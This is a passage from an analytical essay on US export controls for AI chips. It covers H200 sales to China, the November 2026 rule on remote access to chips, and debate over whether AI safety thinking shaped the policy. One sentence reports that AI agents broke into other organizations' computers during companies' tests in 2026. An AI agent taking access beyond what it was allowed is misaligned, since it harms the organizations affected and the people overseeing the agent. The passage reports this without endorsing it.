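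AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, a Reuters report on a hearing in July 2026, quotes Meeks's charge that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China. Meeks pointed out that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest such period in more than a decade. Reuters had also reported that the department was holding back more than 100 proposed additions, including the AI company DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If that report is right, diplomacy affected the controls in a way that would not appear in the preamble to any rule.

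The administration replied partly with an argument about dependence and partly by pointing to the conditions on sales. The Commerce Department said that its H200 licensing followed the January rule, which added significant national security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. This is accurate but incomplete, because a policy that gives applicants a real chance of approval, even with many conditions, is looser than one under which BIS expects to refuse them.

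Kessler defended BIS mainly on its enforcement record. In his prepared statement for the July hearing (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), he reported that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and asked for funding to increase the enforcement staff from 299 positions to 669. He described the bureau's mission as protecting the "crown jewels of the American economy". The statement does not mention the H200 and mentions AI only in the title. When members asked about the diffusion rule, he said it was not worth replacing because it would have stymied the global AI ecosystem, though he expected further rules on chips and AI.

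### What reached China

At the same hearing, Kessler gave the first official confirmation that H200s had begun to reach China. He said there had been "minimal exports" so far and described the number as "very few". By then BIS had approved licenses worth roughly $10 billion, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress.

Mast published the figures on November 19, 2026, under a power the 2018 Act gives his committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the total at more than 879,000 chips approved out of 3.4 million requested. For comparison, the diffusion rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country, such as Poland, receive about 50,000 H100s under standard licenses over three years. BIS approved more than 17 times as many chips for China in about six months, each at least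 as powerful as an H100.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD accounted for 272,000 of these chips, or about 31 percent. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies with alleged military ties. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. The Pentagon's list uses different definitions from the EAR, so BIS did not necessarily break its own condition against military users. But BIS had to judge that these companies' purchases were civilian, and in 2022 it had argued that this was very hard to know. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed sources, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

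Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the records mark the approved orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The Chinese government was one obstacle. According to The Korea Times, Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that Beijing had restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China. Sacks had already acknowledged in December 2025 that China seemed to be turning the chips down because it wanted to make its own. The American plan to keep China dependent required Beijing's cooperation, but Beijing understood the plan's aim because Lutnick had explained it on television.

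## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

### Renting instead of buying

A company in China can use advanced chips without owning them. From October 2023, exporters needed a license to supply the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. But a Malaysian company could buy chips for its own data center and rent them over the internet to a customer in Beijing. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and the customer received only the results, such as the weights of a finished AI model. BIS had advised for years that such rentals fell outside the EAR, because the owner of the chips sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

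The National Law Review (2026) reports that as BIS tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China, but the article points out that there was little need to smuggle chips while renting remote access to them appeared to be legal.

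The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. In the preamble, BIS calls its new control on data centers "a logical extension of existing controls" because exporters already needed a license to send the same chips to the same companies.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

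Under the new control, an exporter needs a license to send listed chips, or computers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 scores slightly more at 8 bits (15,832) than at 16 bits (15,824), and the higher result counts. The number of H100s at the threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

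A data center needs fewer chips to reach the threshold if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 scores 36,000, so 334 of them are enough. The National Law Review calculates that a data center would exceed the threshold with four 72-chip racks of the later B300.

This cluster is small compared with those used to train the largest models. At full theoretical speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, they would need about 19 months to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, and more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the diffusion rule began to control a model's weights. Real training runs take at least twice as long.

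The threshold makes more sense if BIS also cares about running models. Together, the 758 chips have about 60,000 gigabytes of memory, enough for dozens of copies of a model with a trillion weights. BIS writes that it wants to prevent the use of this much computing power for "training or running" advanced models. In 2023 it was mainly worried about training, and its chip limits still allowed the sale to China of the H20, which runs models very well.

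The limits also depend heavily on the customer. The diffusion rule let an ordinary buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS did not think this amount presented significant national security risks. The new threshold for serving Chinese companies is less than half of that amount.

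To comply, the chip seller must find out who the data center's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. The control also applies after the sale. A data center that later begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold needs a license itself, and any data center already doing so had 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

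Chinese companies cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading their work over several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share workloads "as a unified whole". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control also applies when a Chinese company uses a middleman, such as a company in Singapore that rents the chips and trains models for the Chinese company or supplies it with models.

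Two limits weaken the control. The National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. It would not stop a Chinese company from renting a thousand H100s in Texas. BIS will also review license applications for remote access case by case, while it still presumes denial for shipments of Nvidia's newest chips to China. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting Blackwell chips in a foreign data center than of buying them.

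### Five countries, the foundries and the repeal

BIS separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It cites a compliance concern, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". When reviewing applications, it will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and lower their status in the export control system.

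This requirement does not apply to recipients in the five countries if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Concern about diversion partly explains this exclusion, because American companies have more to lose from breaking American law. But the exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, which is closer to a leadership reason.

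The changes for foundries close another way around the controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough American chips can design its own and have them made abroad. Under the January 2025 foundry rule, a foundry could make such chips without a license if BIS had approved or authorized the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had few enough transistors.

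According to the National Law Review, BIS has removed the confirmation routes for designers with a location or ultimate parent in certain countries, including China and the five newly restricted ones. For these designers, BIS generally must have approved or authorized the company itself. BIS wants "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The change also affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight points out that an Israeli chip designer cannot qualify as authorized, so it faces immediate disruption unless it already has BIS's approval.

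The rule also formally repeals the diffusion framework, which BIS had refused to enforce since May 2025. The repeal removes the country tiers, the worldwide license requirement for chips, the special program for data centers, and the control on model weights (entry 4E091). BIS kept its worldwide authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

In the opening summary, BIS gives little reason for the repeal except that the framework was "Biden-era" and had never been enforced. The result is odd, since the rule restricts chips because of the models they can train. BIS controls the rental of 758 H100s to a Chinese company, but it no longer lists the weights of any model, however powerful, as needing a license. An official who considered the models dangerous might have kept 4E091, the control on model weights, and dropped only the tiers, which had angered allies.

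### Who would do the harm

The main reason BIS gives is that the computing power in question can train and run advanced models capable of supporting "military- and intelligence-related activities" that could threaten American security or foreign policy. BIS gives examples of these activities but does not say who would carry out each one. The actors listed in the second column below are inferred from BIS's wording and from the companies that the rule restricts.

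| Example in the preamble | Who would most likely do the harm | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| "More effective" weapons of mass destruction | A state with an existing weapons program | Rival use |
| Advanced conventional weapons | A state's armed forces and arms makers | Rival use |
| Coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption | Intelligence services, military units or hackers working for them | Rival use |
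| Algorithmic theft | Intelligence services or companies in a rival country | Rival use, with some leadership |
| Weaponized disinformation | A foreign government | Rival use |

The item on weapons of mass destruction has changed most since the diffusion rule. In January 2025, BIS warned that AI could help non-experts make such weapons. It now warns that AI could make the weapons more effective, which is mainly a concern about governments that already know how to make them. The passage still mentions weapons of mass destruction, but it no longer cites misuse by non-experts.

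"Algorithmic theft" is the hardest item to classify. BIS does not define it in this passage. It could mean breaking into an American company to steal code or weights, or copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Chinese developers could use rented chips to train the copy. Neither act injures anyone directly the way a weapon does. The main harm would be a smaller American lead in AI, so this example comes closest to the leadership reason.

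The list omits surveillance and other human rights abuses, which BIS had cited in October 2022 and again in the diffusion rule. It also omits the argument BIS had made ten months earlier, when it justified selling H200s to China by the benefits of American leadership in AI. Every example describes what a hostile government could do, and the passage gives no case of a Chinese company using rented chips in any of these ways.

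### The exemption for recommender systems

The control on data centers does not apply if the computing power is used only for "commercial recommender systems", which must exist solely to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. BIS wrote that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the exemption excludes systems that generate new content or incorporate models that can.

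Suppose two Chinese companies each want to rent 2,000 H100s in Thailand, one to predict what customers of its online shop will buy and the other to train a language model. Only the second rental requires a license under this control. In either case, the chips still need a license to enter Thailand if the data center is not American. BIS is therefore targeting AI that can write, program or produce images, rather than Chinese companies' access to computing power as such. That category includes the general-purpose models most useful to an army or an intelligence service.

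The exemption counts against the claim that the rule's only purpose is to hold back the Chinese economy. Recommender systems earn a lot of money for Chinese internet companies, and a government that wanted to hurt those companies would have had no reason to exempt these systems. The exemption does not help to choose between the other explanations, because someone worried about a rival's weapons, terrorists using chatbots, or AI escaping control would restrict the same general-purpose models and exempt recommender systems.

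The exemption covers models that recommend products, but BIS did not extend it to other harmless uses. For example, a data center still needs a license to rent a Chinese hospital enough chips to train a model on X-ray images. Officials may have thought a wider exemption would be too easy to abuse, since a general-purpose model can also read X-rays.

The exemption is also hard to reconcile with one of the stated dangers, disinformation. Disinformation spreads partly because recommender systems decide what people see, and one of the American government's main arguments against TikTok was that China might manipulate those decisions. If disinformation had been a major reason for the rule, officials would probably have treated social media companies more carefully. They seem to have been thinking of the models that write false stories rather than the software that distributes them.

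### What "Super Intelligence" means here

The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout. In AI safety, "superintelligence" usually means a system much more capable than humans at nearly everything, and losing control of such a system is one of the field's central concerns. A reader who knows this usage could easily take the rule for a safety document.

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), published on September 29 as Executive Order 14434, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in agency documents but kept its statutory definition. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which can include a spam filter. BIS states in a footnote that it uses the new term because of the order.

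The exemption shows that the rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general. Holland & Knight quote the definition of commercial recommender systems, which begins by calling them "SI tools", so the term covers even software that recommends products to shoppers. "SI" in the November 2026 preamble is therefore equivalent to "AI" in earlier ones, and counting the word "superintelligence" in government documents before and after September 2026 would not show whether officials' fears had changed.

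### No sign of loss of control

By November 2026, the danger of AI acting on its own was a public issue. That summer, AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during companies' own tests. Officials writing a rule about large amounts of computing power could have mentioned the danger without introducing an unfamiliar idea.

In the rule's opening summary and list of dangers, which set out the reasons for it, BIS does not mention AI that acts against its users' intentions, copies itself or causes accidents. BIS does write about "running" advanced models, but its concern is what the company that rents the chips might do with them.

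The main provisions do not address the risk either. According to A&O Shearman's summary, they require data centers to check who owns their customers, but not to ask whether a customer has tested its model or to watch for an AI agent using computing power without permission. A French company can rent as many chips as it likes to develop autonomous agents for its own use.

The rule's silence on loss of control is better evidence than the silence of 2022, when few officials talked about the subject at all. It is still limited evidence, because the rule was meant to close a gap in the controls on China, and officials could do that without discussing every danger of AI. But data center operators are among the few parties that could notice an unusual use of thousands of chips, so new duties for them would have been a natural place to start if officials had wanted to use export controls against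 runaway AI.

### A rule that BIS says others wrote

In its press release of November 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Other departments usually review BIS's rules, but BIS does not usually say that they wrote them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

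Reports from the preceding days support WilmerHale's view that the government was split over the rule. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes a long argument over companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, especially Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company through which Chinese firms had used such chips. According to its six unnamed sources, President Trump approved action in May, August and on November 5, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Under Secretary Kessler resisted it. On November 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Rubio, the defense secretary and the trade representative favored restrictions, while Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war with China. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

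Bessent made part of the dispute public on November 13, when he said on television that several departments had wanted for months to add Megaspeed to an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department's bureau announced that Bessent's department had helped write the new rule. The wording looks very much like an answer to him, or at least an attempt to make clear who was responsible if the rule caused trouble with Beijing or the industry.

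This reading is uncertain. The argument that Caputo and Curi describe was mainly about restrictions on particular companies, and someone could support a general rule on rentals but oppose action against Megaspeed, or the reverse. BIS may also have meant the sentence only to describe an unusual process. But BIS did not have to include it, and a department proud of its rule would normally have claimed the rule as its own.

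In January 2026 BIS justified chip sales to China on the grounds of American leadership, while the November preamble justified restrictions on the grounds of weapons, espionage and disinformation. If the press release is accurate, a different group wrote the preamble, so the government did not necessarily change its mind in between. Officials also held different views. Bessent said that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not get any Nvidia chips above the H100, although BIS had by then approved hundreds of thousands of exports of the more capable H200 and similar chips.

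In its press release, BIS says that the rule keeps companies from getting around existing restrictions and that the United States leads the world in advanced computing. It does not mention weapons, cyber operations or disinformation. The department that had argued for selling chips thus announced the new restrictions without contradicting its case for sales.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

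John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and "help protect America's lead in the AI race", giving a rival-use reason and a leadership reason in one sentence, as Sullivan had in 2022. He also said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This was true of the Blackwell generation, but he did not mention the H200.

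Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden, wrote that the controversy around Jensen Huang had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Huang had resigned from Nvidia on November 12 after the disclosure of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported that American intelligence suspects her of working for China. China rejects the report.

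The scandal Doshi cites may well explain why the government released the rule in mid-November after months of delay, but it does not explain why officials had wanted such a rule. The rule has detailed provisions on linked data centers, foundries and recommender systems, so it was very probably in preparation before that week, and the House had already passed a bill on the same subject in January.

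China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", much as the commerce ministry had in 2022. It also said the measures broke understandings between the two governments, and it promised a response. In the Oval Office, Lutnick had reportedly predicted this kind of trouble. Malaysia was also tightening its own supervision when the new American requirements came out. Its trade minister had said the week before that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

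### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers questioned whether BIS can regulate rentals. The 2018 Act gives it authority over exports and transfers of items, and someone who rents a chip over the internet never receives the chip. BIS's answer is that a "transfer (in-country)" occurs when a data center abroad starts to use its chips for a restricted purpose, even if nobody moves or sells them. On this theory, BIS is still controlling the chip, and the rental is the use that triggers the control.

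That reading is reasonable for chips that have not yet shipped, because the EAR have long restricted goods according to what the buyer will do with them. It is harder to defend for data centers that already had their chips and their Chinese customers before November 19, and now need a license to continue what they were already doing. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specifically identify which prohibition such a license would lift.

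BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. A company that challenged the rule would certainly also cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the necessary authority, though an agency may ask for clearer powers without conceding that it lacks them.

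A second dispute is over what the October 2023 rule already covered. That rule required a license for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. BIS now writes that this requirement always covered chips exported on behalf of such a company, including when the company rents more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS says companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about these earlier data centers "contestable".

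The text of the 2023 rule supports both sides to some extent. "For an entity" can naturally mean "for the benefit of", and a data center built mainly for one Chinese customer is arguably for that customer. But in the same document BIS asked the public what further rules it might need for cloud companies, and for years afterward many companies openly rented chips to Chinese customers, assuming this was legal. If BIS had thought that many of these arrangements broke its rules, it would have had good reason to object much earlier. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the 2026 rule, two months after they had to start complying with it.

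## What the stated reasons reveal about the influence of safety thinking

### What the first rule left out

Several officials who helped make the Biden administration's chip controls have explained them at length since leaving government. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on the National Security Council (NSC), was the most open about the gap between the stated reasons and the thinking behind them. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a podcast recorded in September 2025, he said that language model development had been a big focus in 2022, but that "the easiest thing for people to understand at the time" was that computers with these chips model nuclear explosions and help design weapons. He called this true, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls".

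The October 2022 preamble emphasized nuclear weapons partly because BIS legally needed a link to weapons before it could restrict the work of US persons. Chhabra adds that many people in 2022 did not expect much from language models, and he said getting people to think a year or two ahead was a "perpetual issue".

So officials did leave an important reason out of the preamble, but as Chhabra describes it, that reason was still about China. He argued that Chinese cloud companies already serve the country's security agencies and will obviously offer them AI too. He also talked about people using AI to help build nuclear weapons, but he treated preventing this misuse as a job for AI developers. Anthropic, where he now works, had built filters against requests for such help with the US nuclear security agency.

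Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, defended the stated reasons more firmly. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said the administration had talked about nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other uses of the chips, and that everything in this justification was "completely true". The controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", he said. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.)

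He and Chhabra disagree less than it seems, because a reason can be true but not enough to explain a policy. Buchanan also expected more than the preamble suggests. When he joined the White House in 2021, he believed computing power would decide how fast AI improved, though he could not yet prove it. In an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he said officials had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after their time in office.

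Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument for a lead over China in computing power is that it "buys us time", and that the United States gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use it to adopt AI. His example was the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used better in the Second. A safety researcher worried about losing control of AI might also want a lead, but would more likely have talked about time for testing and for research on how to control AI.

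### Sullivan and Estevez after office

In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan confirmed that AI was already central to the government's thinking, saying that "even in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT, we had conviction" that AI would transform basically everything and that computing power was central to it. He also explained how his call for the largest possible lead fits with his "small yard" approach. The United States would restrict only a few kinds of chip, but for those it would no longer sell China chips just one generation behind the best.

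Sullivan's most useful interview on safety is The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, because the host, Nathan Labenz, takes AI's existential risks seriously and asked about them. Sullivan said he took them seriously too, but found them "too imponderable at the moment" to be his focus. He worried more about nearer dangers, including cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors. He also said that demonstrations of language models early in his time as national security adviser had "definitely made an impression on me".

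Sullivan therefore knew the safety arguments and partly shared them, yet he explained the chip controls without them. He called it common sense not to give a serious competitor something it could turn into a military and intelligence advantage, and pointed out that the United States had not given China the jet engine either. He added that large language models later changed officials' view of "what exactly is inside the yard". When he discussed managing AI risks, he talked about diplomacy, such as the talks he had started with China on the subject. He seems to have seen chip controls as a way to compete with China and relied on other policies for safety.

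Labenz pressed Sullivan on whether the purpose of the controls had drifted. He said their defenders had first wanted to keep China from certain military applications, then from building frontier models, and now hoped only that the United States could run many more AI systems than China. He asked whether this meant denying Chinese people AI doctors. Sullivan said it did not, and relied on the argument about military-civil fusion that BIS had made in 2022.

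Alan Estevez, the former head of BIS, talks about the controls like the weapons buyer he once was. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he compared access to the best chips with having better radar, and said that the United States never puts its forces "into a fair fight". Before any major control, he and his colleagues went through a checklist:

- What are we trying to achieve?
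- Is the control likely to achieve it?
- Can we enforce it?
- How will it affect industry?
- Do we need allies?
- How is the adversary likely to retaliate?

For the chip controls, Estevez's answer to the first question on the checklist was "to slow down AI development for military applications in China". A safety goal could have gone through the same checklist, but the last question shows what kind of problem the checklist was made for. Estevez gave a similar answer to a trade publication in January 2026. According to Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026), he said that national security officials were concerned about "the outcome of those chips", meaning AI that would be useful to a military.

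Both men had reasons to shade their accounts. Having foreseen ChatGPT makes a former official look good. Chhabra was also Anthropic's head of national security policy when he spoke, and Buchanan disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other companies. Anthropic favors strong chip controls, and in 2025 it had to defend them to an administration suspicious of talk about AI risk, which gave both men a motive to leave safety out. But Buchanan had argued for the importance of computing power in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, and Kendler had put AI first in her briefing before ChatGPT existed. The evidence that officials were thinking about AI all along is therefore strong, though the claim that they thought about it only as a matter of rivalry depends more on their word.

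Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was a harsher critic who also saw a motive other than safety behind the official reasons. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he called the military reason "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thought the real aim was economic competition, since the Chinese army would get the AI it wanted with or without the H20 chip. Ball was not in government in 2022, so this is his interpretation rather than a first-hand account of how officials made the controls.

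### From CSET and the AI commission to the White House

Buchanan and Chhabra had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Saif Khan, who helped design the controls, had also worked there, and Jason Matheny had been its director. According to The Wire China, all four had joined the Biden administration by 2021, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on AI. Gregory Allen told the magazine that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on these policies.

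CSET is the main reason to suspect a hidden safety motive. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds a large share of AI safety research, provided $55 million to start the center in 2019 as part of its program on risks from advanced AI. Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research office, but he had also published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. Very likely, at least someone in this group had thought about the dangers of AI.

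What CSET published about chips, however, was mostly about national competition. Khan and Alexander Mann made the basic argument in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), which goes roughly as follows:

1. The most advanced AI systems need enormous amounts of computation.
2. Specialized chips do this work far more efficiently than ordinary processors. If one is a thousand times as efficient, the gain equals about 26 years of progress in ordinary processors.
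3. A developer with only old or general-purpose chips would therefore face much higher costs, perhaps impossibly high ones.
4. A few companies in the United States and allied democracies dominate the design and manufacture of the best chips, so their governments can restrict who gets them.

Anyone who wants to limit someone else's AI can use the argument, whatever their reason. Khan and another colleague, Carrick Flynn, stated their aim in the title of a second paper from that year, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They wanted to do this by withholding the machines that make the chips. Five years later, Lutnick also wanted to keep China dependent, but by selling it chips.

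CSET's *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021), by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, warned that AI systems could fail in dangerous ways, but the center mostly covered accidents and chip controls in separate publications. Its former staff could have brought safety arguments into the 2022 chip policy without having to learn them first, so the lack of such arguments from them is a little more informative than it would be from an ordinary licensing official at BIS.

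The commission was less connected to the safety movement, though Matheny was one of its members. Congress had set it up to study AI and national security, and its 2021 report recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. A year and a half later, Sullivan called a lead of only a couple of generations inadequate, so the administration went further than the commission, one of its main sources.

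Other parts of the policy's history do not involve these institutions. The Wire China reports that the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to stop sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China. In 2020 the administration also used a foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. McGuire told the magazine that this had shown "we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* notes that he was a career official for over a decade, and he did not need a safety funder to bring him into government.

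The staff also needed support from above. Sullivan recalls in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he created a new NSC directorate for technology and national security and made it his job to follow its work. President Biden wanted the chip controls to be narrow, but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China, according to four people who spoke to The Wire China. A policy with this much backing probably did not need a safety motive to succeed, though the staff from CSET may still have determined its timing and form.

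### Who has claimed or alleged influence

The charge that safety advocates had captured American AI policy became widely known through two Politico reports in 2023. In October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics quoted in the report said the fellows shifted attention from the harm AI was already doing to speculative catastrophes. Horizon denied that it existed to promote particular policies.

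The second report, in December, is more relevant to export controls. It said that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that Matheny had led since 2022, had helped draft the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. BIS later used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in its controls on model weights. If the report is right, a safety funder is linked fairly directly to a number in an export rule, but that link does not extend to the first chip rule, which BIS wrote in October 2022.

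Some people in the safety movement welcomed the charge. In November 2023 the popular blogger Scott Alexander listed Politico's accusation among the achievements of effective altruism, a charitable movement he supports that is behind much of the funding for AI safety. His post is weak evidence of the movement's influence, because he was defending it when its reputation was suffering, just after the attempt to remove Sam Altman as head of OpenAI. He was also repeating Politico's claim, with no knowledge of his own about how officials had drafted the policies.

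The later attacks came from people who wanted to sell more chips. In 2025 Nvidia dismissed the diffusion rule as the product of doomsday science fiction, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it. But most of their objections to the export controls themselves were not about safety. Sacks wanted to allow sales to the rest of the world on reasonable security conditions, and an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that commercial chips were no more of a threat than "commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks". Calling opponents "doomers" is an effective attack in Washington, and a company that has lost billions of dollars in sales has reason to use the label whether or not it is accurate.

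Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Sacks by saying that his company shared the administration's goal of American leadership in AI. Chhabra made a similar case to ChinaTalk for Anthropic's support of export controls, saying that American hardware should not power Chinese data centers, whether to reach the frontier or to "compete with U.S. companies". Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, yet people at the company still argue for chip controls on the grounds of American leadership. Similar arguments in a government document therefore do not prove that its writers cared only about competition.

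Buchanan's remark that the controls do not depend on assumptions about AGI is the best reply to the accusation of capture. A person who expects AI to progress slowly can still want to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese army. This shows that safety thinking was not necessary for the policy, though some supporters may have had safety in mind.

### Influence on the goal

Safety thinking may have influenced what officials wanted the chip controls to achieve, their choice to control computing power, or the thresholds and security conditions in the rules. The evidence is different for each.

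The most plausible safety motive for the controls is an indirect one, the belief that a larger lead over China would give American companies more time to be careful and less reason to skip tests. An official who believed this could support every chip control on China, allow free sales to allies, and never mention AI accidents in a rule's preamble. The design of the rules is as consistent with this motive as with rivalry, so it cannot rule the motive out.

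The interviews are better evidence here, since they gave former officials a chance to argue in their own words that a close race would make American developers careless. Chhabra came closest. He told ChinaTalk that AI might gain transformative abilities within three years and that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race". But he had just said that a tighter race would be bad "from a national security perspective", and he did not say that it would make developers careless. Buchanan wanted the lead so that the government could adopt AI. Sullivan wanted the United States to be first to use powerful AI for military, intelligence and economic purposes.

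Safety was therefore probably not the main goal of the 2022 controls, though it was quite possibly a secondary motive for some of the staff, given where they had worked. In January 2025 BIS took misuse seriously enough to describe the concern at length, and Sullivan's interview suggests that he held it sincerely. But even then BIS did not limit what American developers could publish, so preventing misuse was at most one goal among several.

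### Influence on the choice of computing power

The case that safety thinking influenced officials is much stronger for their choice to target computing power. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal was probably a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. They were at OpenAI at the time, and several were already concerned about AI safety.

The paper measured how a language model's error falls as its developers use more computing power. With the other ingredients in the right proportions, the relationship was approximately

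L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word or part of a word, and C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. To halve it, a developer needs 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

The improvement was small for the resources it required, but it was very regular, and even fairly small reductions in loss brought useful new abilities. Developers could expect better models if they spent more, and the amounts they needed would soon be enormous. An official who accepted this in 2021 could conclude, before there was proof in practice, that access to chips would decide who built the best models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released a few months after the paper, gave Buchanan further evidence.

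Officials could have focused on data instead of computing power. Many people in Washington then described data as the key resource in AI and thought China's huge population gave it an advantage. Buchanan argued against this view in *Foreign Affairs*, and he says the scaling laws had convinced him. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also treats computing power as central. It argues that the controls are really about AI, not semiconductors, and cites an estimate that training runs could need millions of graphics processors by 2030, up from about 25,000 for GPT-4.

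People concerned with safety very probably influenced the choice to target computing power, but that does not mean a concern for safety did. A scaling law is an empirical finding that a general can use as easily as a safety researcher can.

The history of chip policy also limits how much of the controls the scaling laws can explain. According to The Wire China, officials had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment before Biden took office, and the controls on AI chips were a critical extension of that plan. The first Trump administration's policy would very likely have led to some restrictions on Chinese chipmaking anyway. The scaling laws better explain why officials added finished AI chips, which earlier policy had mostly allowed China to buy.

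### Influence on thresholds and security conditions

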